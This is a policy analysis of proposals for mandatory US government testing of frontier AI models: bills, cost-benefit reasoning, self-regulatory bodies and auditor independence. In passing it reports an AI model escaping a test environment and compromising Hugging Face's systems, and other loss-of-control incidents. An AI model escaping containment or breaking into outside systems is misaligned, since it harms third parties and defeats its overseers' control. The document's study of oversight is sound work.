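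In a footnote to the September 2025 guide, they acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. By July 2026 this condition was part of the main argument. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) said the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement. Narayanan still argued that nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work, and spoke of humans and AI forming a "co-superintelligence".

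This is more a change of emphasis than a retreat, but it makes the thesis a less secure basis for policy, because the thesis now explicitly depends on an event that several companies are trying to bring about.

Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could determine whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers briefly thought might hit the Earth in 2032, until better measurements ruled that out. They add that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

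The AI Futures Project compares this attitude to that of some commentators in early March 2020, who thought a global pandemic was too uncertain to plan for. It argues that great uncertainty is no reason to act as if a situation were safe. The comparison supports preparation, but it doesn't justify every restriction. If the danger turns out to be imaginary, a testing agency will have done little harm, whereas a long ban on new models could have done a great deal.

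The philosopher Dan Williams is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, but he concluded in November 2026 that none of their arguments is decisive and that the best of them don't cast doubt on the direction in which AI is heading. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) divides the superintelligence view into three claims: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce systems far beyond human ability, and those systems will transform the world soon afterwards. Williams counts Narayanan and Pinker among the responsible sceptics and finds good reasons to doubt the predicted speed and scale, including the rarity of extraordinary events.

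If Williams is right, the disagreement is largely about how much time governments have. A sceptic who expects slow change can still want governments to start building the ability to test models, since setting up a competent agency takes years.

### Predictions that could settle the dispute

Narayanan and Kapoor did not attach probabilities to their predictions, but they tried to make some forecasts that would show whether AI was behaving like a normal technology. They are also expanding the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into an early warning system for abilities that could transform a field. The table compares their main expectations with those of their critics.

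| Question | Narayanan and Kapoor | Critics |
|---|---|---|
| How fast will AI transform the economy and society? | Over decades | Within years of superintelligence |
| How quickly will AI spread in high-stakes work? | Slowly, with safety and regulation setting the pace | Quickly, with the boldest users setting the pace |
| What happens when AI does most AI research? | Outside bottlenecks still limit its power | Capabilities rise steeply and AI helps to remove the bottlenecks |
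| Can AI clearly beat trained teams at forecasting events such as elections? | No | Probably, since human skill is unlikely to be the limit |
| Can AI clearly beat trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests? | No | Probably, for the same reason |
| Will ordinary methods of control be enough? | Yes, with continued work | Only while AI is close to human ability |

So far, people who expected fast progress have predicted AI's capabilities better than its effects on society. Williams reports that in 2022 a group of expert forecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it reached that standard in July 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, did much better with a scenario he wrote in 2021. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say its predictions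 about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo conceded.

The easiest prediction to test is that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting, especially teams using simple software. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites figures from the Forecasting Research Institute showing that by May 2026 language models had overtaken the median member of the public but were still about 20 per cent behind the best human forecasters. The institute's trend line has them drawing level by mid-2027. Only a clear lead would refute the prediction, provided that both sides agree in advance on how much AI the human team may use.

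On persuasion, the same essay cites a controlled study from 2025 in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, beat humans in most one-to-one debates. Changing somebody's opinion in a debate is very different from getting them to act against their own interests, so this is a weaker test than it sounds. Researchers can't easily test whether AI can get people to act that way ethically, so the best evidence may come from studies of fraud.

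Recursive self-improvement matters most to this dispute. Williams cites an assessment by the research organisation METR that AI probably accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Faster research alone would not settle the dispute, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect the outside bottlenecks to hold even if research speeds up. Strong evidence against their view would be hospitals, factories and government offices changing within a few years of such an acceleration, instead of over several decades.

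## The case for mandatory government evaluation

The argument for compulsory government testing does not depend on how fast AI changes the economy. It concerns what a hostile person or state could do with a new model in the weeks after its release. Supporters in Congress seldom set the argument out in full, but their bills and speeches rest on roughly this reasoning:

1. Some frontier models have weaponisable capabilities, or soon will.
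2. If somebody uses such a model to cause large-scale harm, most of the damage falls on people who neither built the model nor paid for it.
3. Competition punishes a company that holds a model back to test it properly.
4. Only the state has the classified knowledge needed to judge some of these dangers, and the legal power to insist on a test.
5. Therefore the law should compel developers to submit such models to government evaluation.

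The claim about weaponisable capabilities is empirical, and Anthropic's Mythos is the best-known evidence for it. The other premises apply only if this claim is true.

Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction, such as the harm from factory smoke, an externality. A model that helped a stranger shut down a water company would impose a similar cost on the people left without water, who may never have heard of the model's developer. Legislatures can shift some of this cost back onto developers. In October 2026 a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier to sue them, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Lawsuits work less well for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it owns and the victims might have to prove that the attacker could not have carried out the attack without the model.

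Whether competition punishes caution is also a factual question, and the companies mostly agree with their critics that it does, as the labs' request for common rules in July 2026 showed. Rozen (2026) reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that AI-related shares fell worldwide in September after leaders of some of the largest firms called for slower development, which may be a sign of the same pressure from investors. One day's prices are weak evidence, though, particularly because an Anthropic researcher had alarmed people the week before by resigning over the danger.

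Companies could slow a race among themselves by agreement, without government testing. Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, the legislators behind the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, asked the companies for an independently verified agreement to pace development until safety research catches up (Office of Sen. Wiener, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*). This would remove much of the penalty for waiting, provided that every serious competitor joined and none cheated.

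The need for classified knowledge varies with the weapon. To know whether a model's advice on a nuclear device is correct, a tester has to know how such devices work, and much of that knowledge is secret. Secret knowledge matters less for hacking, because private security firms and the labs themselves have much of the expertise. The case for government evaluation also rests on legal power, since only a government can force a company to open its models to a test it doesn't want. But a government can use the same power to make companies hire independent auditors, so someone who doubts the need for secret knowledge has a good argument for mandatory audits but a weak one for government testers.

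The argument also works only if the government's testers are competent and somebody acts on what they find. Its supporters often leave out these assumptions.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A company is about to release a model, and the release has a one in 1,000 chance of leading to an attack that causes $500 billion in damage. The company would bear $20 billion of that through lawsuits and lost business, and victims and taxpayers would bear the rest. Testing the model first would delay the release, which would cost $100 million.

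The company's expected loss from an attack is 0.1 per cent of $20 billion, or $20 million. Even a perfect test would save it no more than that, and the test costs $100 million, so the company ships the model without running it. This can happen even if nobody at the company is reckless or dishonest.

For society as a whole, the expected loss is 0.1 per cent of $500 billion, or $500 million. The test is worth $100 million if it reduces the risk by more than 20 per cent, perhaps because the company repairs a weakness or power companies get a warning in time.

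Now suppose that the chance of an attack is one in ten thousand. Society's expected loss falls to $50 million, and even a perfect test costs twice as much as it saves. A government that required testing would make people poorer on average.

Society gains from a test when *f* × *p* × *D* > *c*, where *p* is the chance of disaster, *D* the total damage, *f* the fraction of the risk that the test removes and *c* the cost of testing. The company gains only when *f* × *p* × *L* > *c*, where *L* is its share of the damage. A legal duty to test improves the outcome only when society would gain from the test but the company would not. With a perfect test and the figures above, that means a chance of disaster between 0.02 per cent and 0.5 per cent. Testing is a waste if the chance is lower, and a sensible company would test voluntarily if it is higher.

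| Chance of disaster | Society's expected loss | Company's expected loss | Who gains from a perfect test that costs $100m? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $50m | $2m | Nobody |
| 0.1% | $500m | $20m | Society, but not the company |
| 1% | $5bn | $200m | Society and the company |

Nobody can measure the chance of an unprecedented attack precisely enough to tell one in a thousand from one in ten thousand, so a supporter and an opponent of testing can agree on every other number and still reach opposite conclusions. This uncertainty favours cheap tests that cover few models. If the agency ran its tests while the company was finishing its own checks, and the delay cost $10 million instead of $100 million, a test that removed more than 20 per cent of the risk would be worth the cost even if the chance of an attack were one in ten thousand.

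The example also oversimplifies by treating the $100 million as the same loss for the company and society. Some of it would be sales that go to a rival during the delay, which hardly hurts society. A rule that covers every developer reduces those lost sales, because rivals have to wait too. But delaying a model like Mythos also delays the repairs that defenders could make with it, so society could lose more than the company.

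### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Mitt Romney and four other senators had already proposed a government office for these risks in 2024. The Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office, in the Commerce Department, would have worked with companies to protect frontier models from misuse, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Sen. Hassan's office.

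A U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), would go further by making evaluation compulsory. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it on 29 September 2025. Within 90 days of becoming law, it would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which oversees the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons.

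The bill covers any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold the state laws use. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. A company would become a covered developer, and its duties would begin, when it takes steps to start a training run.

Each developer would have to take part in the programme and hand over whatever the department requests for it. This includes the system's code, training data and weights, the software that runs it, and details of its design and training. That is much more than any American state demands.

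The department would then offer standardised, classified tests. Its red teams would need skills comparable to those of sophisticated attackers. They would have to try "jailbreaks" (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) at least as good as any the department expects in the real world. Where feasible, outside experts would also run classified assessments. The developer would get a formal report on the risks the tests found, and the department would recommend ways to contain them.

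Hawley and Blumenthal's programme would cover far more than weapons. It would study the likelihood of "adverse incidents" including use by a foreign adversary or terrorist group, threats to infrastructure, AI systems that deceive their operators, and significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. A red team cannot find out in a laboratory whether a model will damage the labour market. The definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" is even looser. It covers any scenario in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions, which, read literally, includes a chatbot writing more paragraphs than the user requested.

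The bill bars anyone from selling a covered system, releasing it (including as an open-source download) or giving outsiders access to it unless they are complying with the duties to take part and hand over material. It sets no pass mark, so a developer that has done both could release its model however alarming the department's report was. But the bill does not define taking part or give the department a deadline, so an official who wanted to hold up a model could argue that the developer had not finished taking part.

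A developer that refuses to take part, or deploys without complying, faces a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit. In the worked example, waiting costs the company $100 million, and the minimum fine would take 100 days to reach that amount. A court would therefore have to set the fine well above the minimum to deter a rich company quickly.

The programme in S. 2938 would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on standards, certification and licences. If artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the department would have to develop options that include "potential nationalization". The bill is therefore mostly a way for Congress to collect evidence before deciding on stricter rules. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan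 AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Office of Sen. Hawley, 2025) likewise presented the bill as a source of transparency.

The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, who sponsored the SANDBOX Act. Almost a year later, Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking for a vote. By then models had broken into outside systems, and the two senators told congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

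### Early access without approval

In July 2026, Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued that the country often fares worst when it sees a danger coming but waits for a disaster before acting. He based this on years of overseeing the intelligence agencies, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, or S. 5061, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release, including its weights and the software needed to run it.

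The agency could not stop the release. Warner's bill does not require developers to get government approval or fix problems, as the law firm King & Spalding points out in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. The NSA would share security guidance, which the developer could ignore. Executive Order 14409, the White House's voluntary framework of June 2026, can give the government more time to examine a model, since companies may offer access up to 30 days before release, but they can also decline to offer it.

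One provision of S. 5061 suits the externality argument particularly well because it would give some warning to the people who would suffer the damage. It would open a secure test-bed to the operators of power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure, and to the firms that write their software, so that they could see what a new model does to their systems before its public release.

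The penalties are weaker than those in S. 2938. The minimum fine for withholding a model is $100,000 a day, so the company in the worked example could pay it for 1,000 days before the fines equaled what it would lose by waiting. A company would also get seven days to avoid enforcement by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access.

In September Warner followed this with a bill that would create an AI Safety Board and move the deadline for access to 45 days before release. Brian Schatz, Hawaii's senior senator, backed it. In an interview with Grube, he argued that Congress should set rules before something "horrifying" happens (*Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*, 2026).

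### The power to block or switch off a model

Other members of Congress wanted the government to be able to act on a bad result. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. Days earlier, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had escaped from a test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Framework by Settra's *The Framework Podcast* (2026). The bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026). It would also require companies to build in a switch that a human can operate, according to Solender.

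A kill switch is meant to stop a model that gets out of control on its developer's computers. It does little to stop an attacker who has downloaded an open-weight model, and it works only if somebody notices the danger in time. Testing before release makes it more likely that somebody will notice in time.

The most serious attempt at a compromise came from Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Senate majority leader, John Thune. Rozen (2026) described three parts of their draft in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Developers would have a "duty of care" to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, but the company could challenge the decision in federal court. States could no longer enforce their own laws on certain AI risks, such as help with nuclear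 or biological weapons.

Who would run the tests remained in dispute. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test models. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test whether the most powerful models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or nuclear weapons. Cruz's public description of the bill mentioned only biological and nuclear threats. The difference matters because recent models have caused the most alarm over hacking.

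*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce the bill within a week. But the negotiators had published no text, and Cruz had cancelled one committee session on AI before the August recess, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). On 29 September, the day of the White House accord, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said any committee vote would now have to wait until after the November election, and added, "I'm frustrated by that."

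Leaders elsewhere offered little support. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering innovation and indicated that the House would do nothing before the election. Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, so neither party could pass one alone.

### The coalition letter of September 2026

On 16 September, while the senators were still negotiating, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026). The signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute and the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies, which don't often campaign together. Bores also signed, as did Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project.

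The signatories demanded that the government, not the companies, set binding safety standards for advanced AI. They also demanded compulsory independent evaluations of models and of how companies develop them. Their third demand, that federal law be a minimum that states can exceed, conflicted directly with the Senate draft.

Their reasons are much like the argument above, with more emphasis on trust. They wrote that companies had not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents involving unreleased models, and that neither the public nor lawmakers could tell whether companies were keeping their safety commitments. They credited the companies with some progress on voluntary transparency, but objected that the companies still decide how much to disclose.

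In the letter, the coalition accepted the case for mandatory testing but took no position on whether only the government can do it. The letter is easy to read as a call for government testing, but a law under which the government writes the standards and private auditors apply them would meet every demand in it.

### After the midterm elections

Cantwell published a framework for catastrophic AI risks in October, the same day as the House draft on liability. Democrats then did well in the November midterms. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, suggested that the results could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, though not an end to the mixture of state laws.

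By early December, members of Congress had put forward three more ambitious proposals, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had circulated a draft of the SAFE AI Act in the House, Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representative Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations for advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would go furthest by requiring approval before any advanced model is released.

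None of them would override stronger state laws. This is a change from June 2026, when Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte published a draft that would have suspended state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their July version of the FRONTIER Act still relied mainly on company frameworks and a yearly independent audit, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026).

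| Proposal | Who would test or check | Government's power over a release | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Department of Energy | Bars release if the developer does not take part | In committee; sponsors still seeking a vote in September 2026 |
| S. 5061 (Warner) | NSA, with 21 days' access | None after the developer has given access | Introduced in July 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | No testing role reported | Shut down or restrict risky models | Introduced in July 2026 |
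| Senate draft (Cruz, Klobuchar, Thune) | In dispute | Block unsafe models, subject to a court challenge | Talks stalled in September 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Regime run by a new Commerce regulator | Block dangerous models | Discussion draft, December 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Regime run by a new Commerce regulator | Block dangerous models | Revised by December 2026 |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Regime run by a new Commerce regulator | Approve each advanced model before release | Introduced by December 2026 |

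### Would a computing threshold catch the right models?

Governor Newsom objected to California's failed SB 1047 on the grounds that small specialised models can be as dangerous as large ones. The same objection applies to S. 2938, and the department could not lower that bill's threshold without a vote in Congress. Somebody also has to notice when a company crosses the threshold. SB 1047 would have placed duties on providers of computing power as well as on developers, as CSIS notes, whereas S. 2938 would only have the secretary outline ways of monitoring hardware later.

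Warner's bill avoids the threshold by covering any model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. But a company may have to test its model to find out whether it must submit the model for testing. The bill also covers models that somebody could modify to perform well at such tasks, which might include almost any strong general-purpose model. A board of officials and outside experts would determine which capabilities count, and developers could contest the duty to register.

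The two methods work better together. The agency can use computing power as a simple first filter, then add smaller models when there is evidence that they are dangerous, as the EU's AI Office already can. Some dangerous models would still be missed, which limits what the law can be expected to achieve but hardly justifies leaving the largest models untested.

### Would testing expose trade secrets?

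Developers also worry about protecting their secrets. In a statement that ArcaMax published, NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected that the audits and data-sharing duties in the June House draft "could risk entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records". Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* explains that the draft relied on auditors licensed by CAISI. S. 2938 would go much further by letting the department demand the weights and training data.

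A government copy of a model's weights is one more copy that could be stolen, and a stolen copy would give a rival or a foreign intelligence service the whole product. S. 2938 provides for classified tests but has no clause on how the department must store a developer's material or to whom it may show it. Warner's bill is a little more careful. It provides closed sessions for proprietary information and requires board members to withdraw from decisions that would directly benefit them or their employers. The withdrawal rule is necessary because some of the board's members would come from AI companies.

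Testers can learn most of what they need about a model without taking a copy of it. They could run it on the developer's machines or in a sealed facility from which nobody can remove the weights, and the law could punish officials who leak trade secrets. Protecting trade secrets is therefore a good reason to rewrite the access clause of S. 2938, but not to reject compulsory testing.

### Does testing lead to licensing?

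The licensing objection is harder to answer. Narayanan and Kapoor accept tests that produce warnings but oppose making developers get permission, and S. 2938 would order the Energy Department to recommend licensing requirements within a year. About fourteen months after Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the bill, Schiff proposed a full licensing system. Dario Amodei's position in 2025 was more limited. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, he wanted Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risk before release, which would not give the government a veto.

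Supporters can reply that Congress would have to pass another statute to turn a recommendation for licences into law. The S. 2938 programme would expire after seven years if Congress did nothing, and Warner's bill would not require licences.

This reply doesn't go quite far enough, because the externality argument applies to fixing weaknesses as well as testing for them. In the worked example, the company wouldn't spend $100 million on a test, since most of the benefit would go to other people. If a compulsory test then found a weakness that cost another $100 million to fix, the company would have the same reason not to fix it. A report alone would add some pressure, because a company that ignored a written warning would look much worse in court, and officials could alert the people at risk. But if that pressure is weak, testing prevents a disaster only when somebody has the power to delay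 the release.

Anyone who accepts the premises about outsiders and competition should probably accept some power to block a model, and opponents of licensing are right to see the connection. But a power to block differs from a licence because a release goes ahead unless the agency acts. If the agency also has to act within a fixed time and give reasons that a court can review, a slow or understaffed agency can't in effect impose licensing by delaying its decisions.

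Even without a statute, the government has been involved in release decisions. Hashim and colleagues describe Schiff's approval system as, in effect, a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. In August 2026, Warner and four other Democratic senators complained that the administration treated new models from Anthropic and OpenAI unpredictably and judged their risk by opaque standards (Office of Sen. Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). A company that fears arbitrary delay may be better off with a law that sets out the tests, the deadline and the right of appeal.

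## Self-regulation under government supervision, and its record in other industries

Congress could also let an industry body set the tests, deadlines and appeals process. Under this arrangement, called supervised self-regulation, AI companies would have to join the body, which would answer to a government agency. American finance has worked this way since the 1930s. Thomas (2026) proposed copying the arrangement for AI in April, in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a looser version that July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*.

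### How FINRA polices stockbrokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body funded by the firms it regulates. Brokerage firms must belong to it, and they have no rival body with softer rules to join instead. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as much as that of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises it.

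FINRA's rules cover matters such as how firms supervise staff, keep records and watch for money laundering. A major rule change goes out for public comment and needs the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. The SEC also sets rules for FINRA's board, where most directors must be independent of the industry.

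FINRA inspects its members as well. If its examiners find that a broker has been trading customers' money without permission, FINRA can fine the firm, make it repay the customers, and suspend or permanently ban the broker. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million, FINRA's largest penalty at the time. A member can appeal a decision within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. If FINRA does nothing, the SEC can bring its own case.

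### Copying the model for AI

Thomas would have Congress create a new agency to fill the SEC's role. Every company above certain levels of computing power, revenue and research spending would have to join a single industry body. Thomas suggests the Frontier Model Forum, through which the big labs already coordinate some of their work on risk. Every major lab except xAI belonged to it in April 2026. The Forum can't force anyone to join or obey, so Congress would have to give it those powers. The agency would keep the final say over rules and punishments, because the constitution limits how much public power Congress can give a private organisation.

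Suppose a lab builds a model that scores above a set level on the industry body's test of biological risk. Before release, the lab must run a list of further tests and submit the results. If the results are bad, the lab must fix the model or not release it. If the lab releases the model anyway, the industry body can suspend it and impose a fine, and the agency can sue if the industry body fails to act.

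An industry body could pay market salaries, borrow safety researchers from the labs to help write the rules, and update a test without waiting for Congress. It would also hold every lab to the same rules, so cautious labs wouldn't lose ground to less cautious competitors. Labs that agree among themselves to slow down risk breaking antitrust law, but a statute could protect them.

Hassabis also proposes a body modeled on FINRA, but it looks more like a testing laboratory. It would set benchmarks that define a frontier model, update its tests perhaps every quarter, and work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on national security risks. At first, labs would voluntarily share models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, even if it was foreign or open-weight.

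| Function | FINRA | Thomas | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for brokerage firms | Compulsory above set thresholds | Voluntary review at first; compulsory later |
| Board | Majority independent of the industry | A seat for each lab, plus independent directors | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives |
| Checks | Monitoring, inspections, investigations | Safety tests and audits | Model tests, with federal agencies and national laboratories |
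| Penalties | Fines, repayment, suspension, bans | Fines, suspension of a model, bans | No American deployment for a model that fails, in the later phase |
| Government's part | SEC approves rules and hears appeals | New agency has the final say | Federal oversight, with details left open |
| Money | Industry fees | Industry fees | Mostly from industry |

Hassabis describes no fines, inspections of companies or appeals, and doesn't say who would decide when the voluntary phase should end. Unlike FINRA, the body he proposes could coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading labs, but that would be very hard to do before it has the power to punish anyone.

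### Where Amodei and Altman agree and differ

Rivals including Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the proposal, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent". Hassabis, Amodei and Altman all want outsiders to test the most powerful models before their public release, and want the United States to take the lead.

Proposals differ on who can stop a release. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares frontier models to aircraft and wants the government to have the power from the start to block or reverse a release, as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground a plane. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and the automation of AI research where it makes those dangers worse. Anthropic's accompanying summary, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would apply the rules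 to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU's fuller duties begin, if the developer also has more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. Fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with each violation.

Amodei is less particular about who runs the tests and would accept either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The private option is fairly close to what Hassabis eventually wants, so the two men differ mainly on when the power to block should begin and who should hold it.

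OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a law requiring the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before release, once CAISI has enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend fixes but could not approve or block a release. The company would have to publish the findings and its response, and could release the model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. That clause protects companies from a slow agency, but it also means that a government could make the system ineffective just by underfunding CAISI.

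In a July article in the Financial Times, Altman also proposed an international forum of governments and technical experts that would set standards and make AI available to countries and companies that follow them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Axios compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Losing access to the best models might be a stronger penalty than a fine, though mainly for countries without a frontier lab of their own.

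Critics worry that the big labs would write rules that favor themselves, since they already have the lawyers and government contacts to get through a complicated approval process. Thomas replies that a frontier model already costs billions of dollars, so the cost of compliance would hardly keep anyone out. That is convincing while frontier models stay so expensive, but a small firm that found a much cheaper way to train one could reasonably complain, particularly if its established rivals each had a seat on the board.

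### What an independent auditor would examine

All of these plans need outsiders who can look inside a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes the fullest design. Auditors would check whether a company's safety claims are true and whether its practices are adequate, judged against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The yearly audit in Illinois mostly checks whether the company's claims are true.

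The auditors would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. They would examine the whole company, not only its finished products, because a model can do damage before release, for instance if employees give it access to the company's own servers.

How much an audit proves depends on what the auditor gets to see. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels". At AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the leading labs, auditors see more confidential material, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at the organisation. At AAL-4, auditors could rule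 out any serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet do an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4, because the technical methods don't exist.

Depending on the level, access could include a model's internal workings, training records, how a company divides its computing power, minutes of decisions, and interviews with staff. The most sensitive material might go only to a few auditors, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Because AI systems keep changing, auditors would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions change. Major releases and serious incidents would trigger a new review.

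Payment is the weakest part of the design, because auditors have a reason to go easy on a company that chooses and pays them. Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between labs and audit firms. They say other ways of paying auditors need urgent study, but don't choose one. They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an audit firm's accreditation, like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom.

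### The dispute over who is independent enough

In September 2026, Amodei (2026) promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with about the same access as employees. The White House accord later that month included a layer of external audit. But Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing safety evaluators were too close to the labs.

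Most of the criticism concerned METR, a non-profit that had investigated the OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face. Some of its staff have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The movement's donors have paid for much of the research on AI risk. One of the lead outside investigators of the attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier labs and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

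Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered "No". METR had disclosed that some staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some lab employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argued that METR had too few people and that all its authority at Anthropic depended on Anthropic's permission. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks can't dismiss their supervisors.

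On 15 October Anthropic announced that a METR team had started work. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto what they published. Anthropic could still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). The effect of this power depends on how Anthropic uses it. Abuse would be easier to spot if evaluators at least had to say when they had cut something and roughly why.

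Hiring an ordinary business firm as the evaluator avoids the social ties, but the firm still depends on the company's money. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and Accenture, a large consultancy, each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) noted that Anthropic will pay Accenture, though it admits that a shared fund or government money would be better. A month after the announcement, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed independence among the things evaluators need, which includes owning no shares in the company they evaluate.

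Evaluators have tried to write their own standards through the AI Evaluator Forum, a group formed by twelve research organisations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objected that many of these organisations share donors and staff with one another and with the industry. Bak-Coleman's follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), found gaps in the Forum's conflict-of-interest rules. The employment check misses recent jobs at a lab and pending job offers, and no rule can stop evaluators from worrying that they will lose access next time if they write a harsh report.

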